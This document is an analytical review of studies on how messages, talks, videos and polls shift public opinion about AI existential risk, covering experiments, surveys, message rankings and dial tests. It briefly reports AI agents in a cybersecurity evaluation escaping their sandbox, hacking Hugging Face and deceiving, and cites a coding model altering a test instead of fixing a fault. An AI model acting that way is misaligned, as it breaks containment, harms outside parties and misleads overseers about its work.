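Company heads may be a special case. The American research firm Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals gave moment-by-moment reactions to scripts about AI. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei worked fairly well in convincing liberals that catastrophic risks deserved concern, but did not convince conservatives. In the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI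 model that had escaped its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Both groups then found catastrophe plausible.

This was not a randomised test. Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from dropping the executives, adding the incident or improving the rest. But the result suggests that it would be worth comparing the executives with the incident in a randomised experiment, since the credibility of a documented event doesn't depend on the audience's trust in the person who describes it.

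### Videos, and the size of the effects

Most of the money described earlier went into video, yet nobody seems to have published a randomised test of a video about existential risk. Surveys without a control group, such as the one in *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk*, found larger gains from videos than from articles. The nearest randomised trial is *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which showed 470 people one of three short videos about language models or no video at all. Presenting the models as companions affected which mental capacities people attributed to them. The trial didn't deal with risk, but it shows that a short video can change what people believe about AI and that this kind of experiment is practical. Paying 1,000 people $10 each to watch either the *AI 2027* video or an unrelated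 one would cost $10,000, a sixteenth of what the *AI 2027* video cost to make.

The results from written material are hard to compare because each team used its own scale. One rough solution is to divide each shift by the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers:

| Experiment | What people rated | Shift | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, first study | AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | 0.28 | 7.0% |
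| Hoes and Gilardi, third study | The same (1–5) | 0.25 | 6.3% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third study | The same (1–10) | 0.31 | 3.4% |
| Slate Star Codex | Concern about AI risk (1–10) | 0.5 | 5.6% |
| AI Impacts, main round | Probability of extinction or loss of power (0–100%) | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, critical text | AI's effect on the environment (−100 to 100) | 29.4 | 14.7% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, critical text | Support for environmental rules on AI companies (−100 to 100) | 5.4 | 2.7% |

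The figures from Slate Star Codex and AI Impacts are changes from before to after, while the others are differences from a control group. A better comparison would also account for how widely answers varied in each experiment, because the same shift means more when most people give similar answers.

Even so, the shifts on existential risk are all small, between 1 and 7 percent of the scale. The environmental text moved beliefs about twice as far as the largest of these shifts. Most people had probably never thought about how much electricity AI uses, and the text supplied a fact that directly answered the question. To be persuaded by a warning about extinction, people have to accept a long chain of reasoning, and many already have an opinion about it from films.

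In the last two rows, the critical text made people far more pessimistic about AI and the environment but hardly changed their support for regulating it, even though they were asked about regulation only a few minutes later. Support was already fairly high, with a control group average of 42, so there may have been less room for it to rise. The same may be true of regulation to prevent catastrophes.

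### How long the effects last

Hoes and Gilardi, Johanna, and AI Impacts report no follow-up with the people they surveyed. Scott Alexander contacted his readers again after a month, when concern had fallen by about 0.2 points and roughly two-thirds of the original effect remained. Readers of each of the four AI essays were still more concerned than readers of the placebo.

That is encouraging, but only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who answered the first survey answered the second. People who found the subject tedious or upsetting may have been the most likely to drop out. Regular readers of Slate Star Codex also had other chances to read about AI during the month, though this applied to the placebo group as well.

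*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a much longer follow-up, on other subjects. People discussed an issue in writing with either a skilled human persuader or an AI system, and researchers contacted 2,782 of them again five to ten months later. The human persuaders had shifted attitudes by 7.3 percentage points straight after the conversation, but only 0.4 points remained at the follow-up, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The AI system's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. These were individual conversations in which the persuader could answer objections, so the effect of a headline or a short article would probably not last any longer.

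The results of the two follow-ups can both fit the same process, though they may look contradictory. If a third of the remaining effect disappears every month, two-thirds is left after one month and less than 2 percent after ten. Forgetting usually slows down over time, so real effects might last somewhat longer. A campaign group's article could still influence voters if it reaches them a week before an election, but the same article a year earlier would probably have to be followed by many others.

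## Surveys taken before and after real talks, articles and videos

Campaigners also want to know how a real lecture or a news clip about AI affects its audience. The cheapest way to find out is to ask the same people the same questions before and after. Each person's first answer serves as the baseline for the second, so differences in age, politics or education matter much less, and a survey of fewer than a hundred people can detect a modest shift. But this method doesn't show how those people would have answered the second time without the lecture or clip.

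The lack of a comparison group is the design's most serious weakness, because people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the talk. When AI Impacts asked Americans twice how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similar disaster, those who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often than other respondents, in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

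The other weaknesses tend to make a talk look more persuasive than it was. People who choose to attend may already be partly convinced. Demand effects, in which people give the answers they think the researchers want, are more likely than in an experiment that asks only once. Listeners who found the talk boring or annoying may also skip the second questionnaire.

### Early studies of news articles and videos

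The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risk, ran some of the first surveys of this kind about AI. Alexia Georgiadis tested ten items on 500 Americans and Dutch people, 50 for each item. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Otto, 2023) summarises her results. Three items were videos: one of Elon Musk, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking. The other seven were articles, three of them Dutch. Participants came from Prolific and didn't choose what they read or watched, so self-selection was less of a problem than in a survey of a lecture audience.

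On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5 percent beforehand and 20.3 percent afterwards. This 6.8-point rise is about five times the one AI Impacts found with short written arguments, though the questions differed and a whole article or video gives people more information.

The Observatory also asked participants to list events that could cause human extinction. It counted participants as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it up. On average 40 percent did so, ranging from 26 to 64 percent across the ten items. This figure counts only increases, so it could not be negative even if other participants moved AI down the list. The test was also easy to pass, because someone who has just read an article about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked what might cause extinction, whether or not the article convinced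 them.

Videos raised the extinction estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. There were only three videos, so one effective clip could account for much of the difference, and the CNN clip did especially well. One reader of the summary attributed that clip's effect to Hawking's reputation. Another, Jakub Kraus, replied that most of the clip is an interview with the film-maker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects. Participants said they trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. The Observatory didn't show them the same video attributed to two different sources, so it can't tell how much that trust affected their answers.

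In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items, again on 50 people each, all of them American. It added a question about how concerned they were about existential risk from AI. The shifts were:

| Item | Added AI to the list or moved it up | Rise in extinction estimate (points) | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on AI going rogue | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
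| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | – | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | 8 | 0.7 |

Yudkowsky's article, which demanded that governments shut down AI development, produced the largest rise in extinction estimates. An article co-written by Barten, the Observatory's director, produced one of the two smallest. The ranking is uncertain because each item had only 50 participants. For example, the 18-point gap in awareness between CNN and either Fox News item has a margin of error of about 19 points.

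Taken together, the two Fox News items raised awareness less than the others. The Observatory suggests that trust explains this, since more than 80 percent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time, compared with roughly 58 percent for Fox News. But the content also differed: the Fox News video was about the White House's response to concerns over AI, while CNN and CNBC each had an expert arguing for a pause. The researcher Peter Wildeford also pointed out that 74 percent of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Regular Fox News viewers might have reacted differently to the same material.

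*Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports what participants in the April surveys thought of a six-month pause on training models more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The share who said that AI laboratories should pause rose from 24 percent before they read or watched anything to 39 percent afterwards. Support for a government moratorium, if the laboratories didn't act quickly, rose from 22 to 35 percent. The summary describes a majority as in favour of a pause or of considering one, but that majority includes the people who answered "maybe".

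Support for a pause by the laboratories was highest after the CNN and CNBC items, at 54 percent. Viewers of both had just heard that AI needed a pause, so this could be persuasion or a demand effect. Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote in a referendum on the subject. This rating rose by 1.5 points after the CNN item and Yudkowsky's article, and by 0.3 points or less after the Fox News items.

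These results are now mainly of historical interest. The Observatory first surveyed public awareness in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Before seeing any material, 7 percent of its American participants named AI among three likely causes of extinction. The figure rose to 12 percent by April 2023, and *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that it reached 34 percent in 2026. The Observatory calls this a rough measure because some participants give careless or inconsistent answers. Still, many people in the early surveys had probably not met the idea before, and a similar article might shift opinion less today. AI companies have also long since trained models more capable than GPT-4.

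### Asking people how much they changed

In a pilot study for *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk, chosen at random. He did not survey them beforehand, but asked afterwards whether the reading had affected their concern and their support for federal regulation. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned, and 81 percent said they were more supportive of regulation. Participants spent three minutes on average reading and answering. Twenty were Wilson's friends and relatives, and he recruited the rest through Prolific for about $126.

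Wilson considers this definitive evidence that short texts can change people's minds, but the design is weaker than a before-and-after survey. He had no earlier answers to compare, so he had to rely on people's impressions of how much they had changed. Someone who was already worried may report being more concerned only because the text reminded them of the subject. Friends may also want to be encouraging.

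The answer options made this worse. People could say they were less concerned, unchanged, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned, so someone answering at random had a 60 percent chance of reporting more concern. Wilson scored the options from −1 to 3, so random answers would average 1.0. His participants averaged 1.5 for concern and 1.7 for regulation, which look like much smaller effects against that baseline than against zero. In the main AI Impacts survey, which recorded answers before and after, only a fifth of people raised their estimate. AI Impacts asked about probability rather than concern, but the difference in method probably explains part of the gap between the two results.

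Wilson's random assignment did allow a fair comparison of the four texts. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### A lecture at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), published in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that he began with a hypothetical about mad scientists who breed highly intelligent razor crabs and plan to let them control factories and weapons. He argued that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that the systems learn to pursue imperfect stand-ins for what people want. For example, a coding program may alter a test instead of fixing the fault it revealed. He wants to stop work on superintelligence but keep chatbots, self-driving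 cars and AI for medical research.

The talk lasted about 13 minutes. Soares then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions from the audience for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, including that language models learn from human writing, which might help them understand human goals.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of the audience at an event where Kestin and Soares were the two men on stage. They give enough detail for readers to check much of their reasoning, and they acknowledge most of the survey's limits. But they chose the questions and interpreted the answers, and Soares had an obvious interest in showing that his talk worked.

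About 180 people attended. The first questionnaire received 129 responses and the second 113, and 89 people completed both. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages.

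The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 didn't change their answer. The paper's abstract emphasises the median, which rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from wide ranges, so the median jumps 20 points as soon as the middle person's answer moves from the 40–60 percent range to the next one up.

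The shifts differed by how much people said they had already known about the arguments. One person who had known nothing isn't shown:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' opinions probably moved most because the standard arguments were new to them. The fall among self-described experts came from only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections raised on stage. But they asked about familiarity only after the event, so the talk could have influenced the answers. For example, a listener who had just rejected Soares's argument might have been more inclined to claim expertise.

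The audience was not at all typical, even of Harvard. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates who were given the same statement in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates. *Harvard Science Book Talk* had advertised the event by asking how a superintelligence could wipe out our species, so people who found the idea absurd probably stayed away.

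The first estimate of 50.5 percent was also far above the 5 percent median that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though the researchers didn't have to assume that nobody would restrain the companies. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from that survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the survey, argues that its framing promotes the idea of an existential threat.

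Drop-out probably matters less here. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered it falls from 6.4 points to 4.4. To cancel the rise, those forty people would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points each, which seems unlikely. These calculations leave out the roughly 50 people who attended but didn't answer the first questionnaire.

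### What a comparison group would have added

Random changes of mind should go up about as often as down. If all six downward moves at Harvard were random, about six of the upward moves probably were too, which leaves 23 people, or roughly a quarter of the sample, whom something pushed upward. Kestin and Soares express the imbalance as a likelihood ratio. They compare the chance of the observed result if each change has a 29 in 35 probability of being upward with its chance if each change is a coin toss:

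(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

So chance is a very poor explanation for the upward moves. But the ratio would be the same if every upward move had been caused by politeness to the speaker. The organisers had also told participants that they would compare views from before and after the event, which made it easy to guess what the organisers were looking for.

A comparison group would help show how much of the 6.4-point rise at Soares's event was due to the event itself. For example, another 89 people from the same mailing lists could have attended a lecture on black holes that evening and answered the same questions about AI before and after it. If their average estimate had stayed the same, the whole rise would look like an effect of Soares's event. If it had risen by two points, perhaps because the first questionnaire made them think about the subject, the event's effect would be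 4.4 points. For a fair comparison, the organisers would have to assign people to the two lectures at random.

Using a lecture on black holes as a control wouldn't remove the demand effect, since its audience would feel no pressure to please anyone about AI. To reduce that pressure, the organisers could have surveyed a random half of the audience beforehand and the other half afterwards, so that nobody had an earlier answer to adjust. But this design needs many more people. If estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two groups of 90 would have a margin of error of about nine points, too large to detect a 6.4-point rise reliably. Detecting a rise of that size would take about 350 people in each group. Even then, people might give the answer they thought the speaker wanted. A survey by someone else a few weeks later would reduce that problem and show whether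 the effect had lasted.

### A debate with opponents on stage

Kestin raised objections as the moderator, but in June 2023 the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate with two speakers on each side. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, and 92 percent said they were open to changing their minds.

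Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent changed their opinions, and the overall movement was towards LeCun and Mitchell. Even that small shift is uncertain, because the voting system failed at the end of the evening and the organisers collected votes by email. Commenters on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* noted that some people may never have sent theirs. A slightly higher response rate among LeCun's supporters could explain the result.

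The debate and the Harvard event aren't directly comparable, because someone who raised their estimate from 50 to 70 percent at Harvard might have voted the same way twice in a debate with only two options. But the difference in direction fits the experiments in which opposing arguments cancelled each other out, and is a reason to doubt that Soares would have shifted opinion as much against a determined opponent.

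### More confident after an hour

Kestin and Soares also asked people how confident they were in their risk estimates. On a five-point scale, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17 to 28 percent. Newcomers' confidence rose most, by an average of 0.8 points. People who became more confident also tended to raise their risk estimates, though the link was fairly weak. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people had genuinely updated their beliefs.

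The extra confidence is useful to a campaign group, since people who feel sure of a view are probably more willing to act on it. The confidence can also be reasonable, because someone who began with a guess and then heard an argument, some objections and the replies has more to base a view on.

The people who knew least gained the most confidence after hearing one advocate for an hour. AI researchers disagree widely on the same question and often seem unsure of their own estimates, so a newcomer who learned about that disagreement might sensibly become less confident. The top of the confidence scale was also labelled "firm, unchangeable view", which a university would not want its audience to move towards. The link between confidence and higher estimates doesn't rule out a demand effect, because a listener who wanted to please Soares could have raised both answers.

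The Observatory's early work prompted a similar argument about fear. In the comments on *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a reader planning a similar project didn't want to measure success by how many people had "a new nightmare to stress them out". The Observatory's representative replied that people have a right to know. A talk by Anders Sandberg had convinced him of the risk, and although this had sometimes caused him stress, he had never regretted hearing it. Another commenter suggested asking people whether society should fund research to make AI safer. Someone could answer yes to that without feeling certain or frightened about the future.

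## Tests that compare messages with one another

A campaign group often has many possible messages but can afford to promote only one or two. A randomised experiment that tested 18 messages on a thousand people each would need 19,000 participants, including a thousand in a control group. Maximum difference scaling, which market researchers call MaxDiff, lets a single sample judge every message. Participants see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling from each set.

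Suppose 100 people each see these four messages about AI, with invented results:

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| AI chatbots could harm your children | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| AI could help criminals cheat you | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| AI could end the human race | 10 | 45 | −35 |

A message's score is the number of people who found it most compelling minus the number who found it least compelling. The four scores add up to zero, because everyone who picks a best message also has to pick a worst. Unless all the messages tie, at least one must score below zero, even if all four would persuade people.

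The scores in the table fit two different outcomes of an experiment with a control group equally well. The four messages might raise support for AI regulation by 9, 8, 6 and 5 percentage points, in which case the extinction message would be effective but the weakest of the four. Or they might change support by 2, 1, 0 and −2 points, in which case the extinction message would reduce it.

The messages people find most compelling may not be the ones that change their opinions most. People may pick the message they already agree with, which would change their minds least. In the AI Impacts survey, for example, people found the placebo about music production compelling, but it did little to raise their estimates.

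Asking people to choose between messages avoids two problems with ratings. Many people who rate messages from one to ten give nearly everything a high mark, and some mark more generously than others. A forced choice suits a group that has already decided to campaign and needs to know which of its slogans people like best.

### Eighteen messages about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues ran a MaxDiff test on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They recruited through five online survey panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant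 made 15 choices, each from four randomly selected messages.

Each participant saw each message just over three times on average, so participants judged each message about 3,500 times in total. With that many judgments, chance can explain only small differences in scores.

Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and people were more likely to pick messages on the other three themes as least compelling. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

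The appeal of other themes also depended on the audience. People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, and those aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. These messages also concern mass death, so their third place fits poorly with the argument that people reject messages about extinction to avoid thinking about death.

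Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their test can't establish that because it had no control group and recorded preferences between messages rather than signatures or letters. The existential-risk messages could have ranked last and still made people more willing to act than seeing no message would have.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a subject. One of the three on mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that the theme's average rises to zero without it, meaning people picked the other two as best about as often as worst. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that theme mattered more than style, since jobs and children beat the other themes whether a message stated a risk, appealed to consensus or told a story.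 That makes one unlucky line a less likely explanation for existential risk's poor result, but they acknowledge that they tested very few of the possible messages.

Focus group participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So jobs, the theme people found most compelling, might not produce the most petitions. Messages about children scored more consistently than those on any other theme, and participants in the focus groups kept returning to teenagers who had died after conversations with chatbots. Children may be the safer theme for a campaigner who wants political action, although the test didn't measure whether messages on either theme led to it.

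Seismic and its partners campaign on AI and fear catastrophe themselves, so they had no reason to downplay it. But they had already argued, on psychological grounds, for starting with near-term harms, and the result supports that strategy. In a fairer test, MIRI would write the messages about existential risk and Seismic would write the ones about jobs.

A ranking also depends on what is in the list. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies how people reason, had participants rate 16 concerns about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were rated well above the rest, and none of these was among Seismic's six themes. The other concerns had similar ratings, so their exact order means little. If Seismic's list had included misinformation and scams, jobs might not have come first.

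### What people in five countries worry about

In June 2025, four months before the message test, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their children might develop a romantic relationship with an AI.

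Trippenbach and colleagues also write that around 60 percent of people in various polls, including Seismic's, are concerned about losing control of AI. So when people can report more than one concern, about as many worry about loss of control as about jobs. Losing control of AI needn't mean extinction, which Seismic found ranked lowest among people's concerns about AI. Still, a message can come last in a forced choice even if most people share the worry behind it.

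Seismic's founder, Sander Volten, was more hopeful about the survey, saying in the press release for the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* that it "proves that AI already is a matter of public concern". People ranked AI low among their problems, which seems to contradict him, but they also expected it to make almost everything they care about worse. Someone who blames AI for unemployment may name unemployment as the problem without mentioning AI. If many people think this way, asking them how important AI is will understate how much they care about its effects.

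*Under ytan* (2026), which the Swedish think tank Futurion produced with Seismic, takes up the same idea. Swedes said how serious various problems are today and whether AI would make each one better or worse in five years. They expected AI to worsen nearly all of the problems, and were more pessimistic than people in the five countries had been a year earlier. Swedes may be more pessimistic than other Europeans, or people everywhere may have become more pessimistic during that year.

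Seismic also looked for people whom a campaign could mobilise. Participants in the five countries placed themselves between two opposite statements on each of 15 questions. A statistical program sorted them by their answers into 20 groups, and Seismic picked five that combined worries about AI with a habit of civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI eagerly but fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older, better off and socially progressive, and 60 percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

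Sorting people this way can help a campaign choose where to advertise, but it doesn't show that either group would respond, because Seismic selected them partly for being active already. World Guardians feel that their own jobs are fairly safe and worry more about future generations, so messages about humanity's future may rank higher with them than they did nationally. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss the message test by age, sex, parenthood and vote, but not by these groups.

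### Dial tests and the Hugging Face break-in

Engagious used dial tests to assess whole scripts instead of single lines. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial, or move a slider on a screen, up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Researchers average the settings moment by moment to see which sentences people like or dislike, and a group discussion helps explain why. The firm ran one round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and another on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

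Engagious expected a script would have to begin with problems people already see, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. Once listeners trusted the script, it could introduce catastrophic risks and then call for regulation. In the first round, the section on catastrophe used the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which failed to convince conservatives.

The second script used a recent event in place of the executives. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Engagious told its participants that an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and engaged in deception.

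Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified to learn of it. Both conservatives and liberals now found catastrophic risks plausible, though some had earlier seen them as fearmongering. Engagious had not expected to need a real example.

The change of evidence may not explain all of the improvement. The first script also claimed that AI makes people dumber, which participants didn't believe of themselves, while the second claimed instead that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. The second script also admitted that the dangers sound like science fiction. That may have answered an objection many listeners were about to raise, and several of them compared the break-in to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Engagious calls the effect of the Hugging Face story "sizable" but gives no dial readings and no number of participants, so outsiders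 can't judge how large or reliable it was.

Also, the break-in shows only that AI agents can get out of a test environment and attack an outside company. For AI to end humanity, systems would need far greater abilities and people would have to fail to stop them. Some listeners may have drawn a bigger conclusion than the facts support. But campaigners can describe the incident accurately and still make it frightening, which was harder with the simulated "murder" in Spartz's video.

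Conservatives may have resisted the executives because they distrusted the speakers or because they disbelieved the message. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, describes a way to separate the two explanations. The institute showed American voters quotations about AI from prominent people, including Altman, without naming them. Researchers could show half of a conservative sample Altman's warning with his name and the other half the same words without it. The difference between the groups would show how much his name reduces agreement with the warning.

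Participants in the first round supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis. This is encouraging for campaigners who want to lead with near-term harms, because people apparently don't need to believe in extinction to support safeguards against it. But the proposals were moderate, so the result is little evidence of whether people would support MIRI's worldwide halt. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

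Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development. Participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy, and they rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. A script written by the industry's campaigners might have done better.

Engagious always planned to start with present problems, so its tests can't show whether opening with extinction is a bad idea. To find out, it would have to play the same script in two different orders to two randomly assigned groups.

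### Why the rankings and the experiments differ

Seismic's participants put existential risk last, yet people who read Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about it rated AI more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who read none. Both results can be right, because Seismic compared warnings about existential risk with other warnings, while Hoes and Gilardi compared them with no warning. The two studies also measured different things, and people can come to believe that AI is dangerous but still say that a message about their job would be more likely to make them sign a petition.

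The length of the messages probably matters too. The line about the AI therapist has 14 words, and Trippenbach and colleagues kept all 18 messages about the same length. Fourteen words are too few for the argument most people need before they believe that software could kill everyone, but parents can see why harm to a child matters without an argument. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, and Engagious's listeners heard a whole story. Seismic's ranking is therefore a better guide to placards and advertisements than to articles or half-hour videos.

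Some researchers even expect warnings of disaster to be unusually effective. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether reading descriptions that make AI sound human changes what people think of it. To check whether a single reading session could shift opinion at all, the researchers gave one group articles about severe, large-scale dangers, which they chose because earlier work suggested that warnings can change how people see AI. Their choice reflects an expectation rather than a finding, but that expectation is the opposite of Seismic's.

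The best message also depends on the campaign's goal. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people about AI in March 2026 and found widespread concern about job losses. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that, according to the last slide of the firm's report, the purpose was to find the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats". ITIF is a technology policy think tank with industry funding, so it has its own interest in discrediting the poll. Its point is still useful for campaigners who worry about AI becoming a partisan issue, because a message that wins votes for one party could do well in such a test but make it harder to pass a law that needs votes from both.

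Social Change Lab, which had sought money for survey experiments on AI messages, ran a preregistered randomised trial in March 2026. The trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends it to readers who want evidence on whether talk of catastrophe moves people outside the field. Willingness to act is closer to what campaigners want than a preference between slogans, but the studies of climate films showed that people often don't act on such intentions.

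A further experiment could give 1,000 people Seismic's best message about jobs, another 1,000 its best message about existential risk and a third 1,000 no message, and then offer everyone a real petition for compulsory safety tests. If 10 percent of the control group signed, a rise to 14 percent in either of the other groups would usually be large enough to detect. If both messages raised the number of signatures, existential risk would be a weaker theme but still an effective one. A second petition, for an international halt to work on superintelligence, would show whether people who sign the first because they fear for their jobs also support the halt that MIRI wants.

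## National polls, public attention and political response

In the three years after the 2023 extinction statement, outreach on AI expanded from open letters to books, films and paid videos. If this outreach changed national opinion, polls that repeat the same question should show some of the change. According to Our World in Data, a British research site, most surveys on AI give only a snapshot, so comparable long-run data are rare. What a poll measures also matters. Someone can believe that AI might cause extinction without worrying about it, worry without wanting new laws, or want new laws without caring enough to vote on them.

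### Polls that repeat a question

The most useful series on extinction comes from the British polling firm YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). The series also has one figure for late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs), two for 2025 (YouGov) and one for spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

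| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 |

The one-point difference between the first and last figures is not meaningful, because the two latest polls have margins of error of about four points. Concern probably fell to 36 percent in the year and a half after the extinction statement, then recovered to 45 percent, roughly where it had started. Campaigners can therefore cite the rise from 2024 to 2026 as evidence that outreach works, while sceptics can point out that concern showed no net change from 2023 to 2026 despite three years of outreach.

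The position of the question also varied. In April 2023 it was the last of three questions in a poll that also asked about a six-month pause in AI development. In 2026 it came thirtieth, after questions about deepfakes, harmful weapons and lost jobs. Either context might have made people more worried, but the size of any effect is unknown.

The longest American series on AI in general, reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, shows a different pattern. The share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It rose to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since, with 52 percent again in June 2026. Nearly all of the rise came in the months when people first tried ChatGPT, before any of the popular videos described earlier existed.

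The share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026, while it fell among people aged 50 to 64. Successful outreach on YouTube and TikTok might produce this pattern, since young adults watch a lot of online video. But worry about jobs might also explain it. The share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent over the same two years, and many of them were looking for their first job.

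In Britain, YouGov (2023), which had asked the question for six years, found a 10-point rise in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival. Newspapers had just covered the extinction statement widely, so the rise may be the best evidence in any national poll that a piece of outreach changed opinion. But ChatGPT and its successor had also appeared since the previous survey and made AI familiar to millions of people who had rarely thought about it.

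### How much the wording matters

In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, had YouGov ask voters about the extinction statement, and 70 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. People can agree because they expect a catastrophe or because they think even a small chance of one deserves attention. Questions about how likely extinction is, or how much it worries people, get very different answers.

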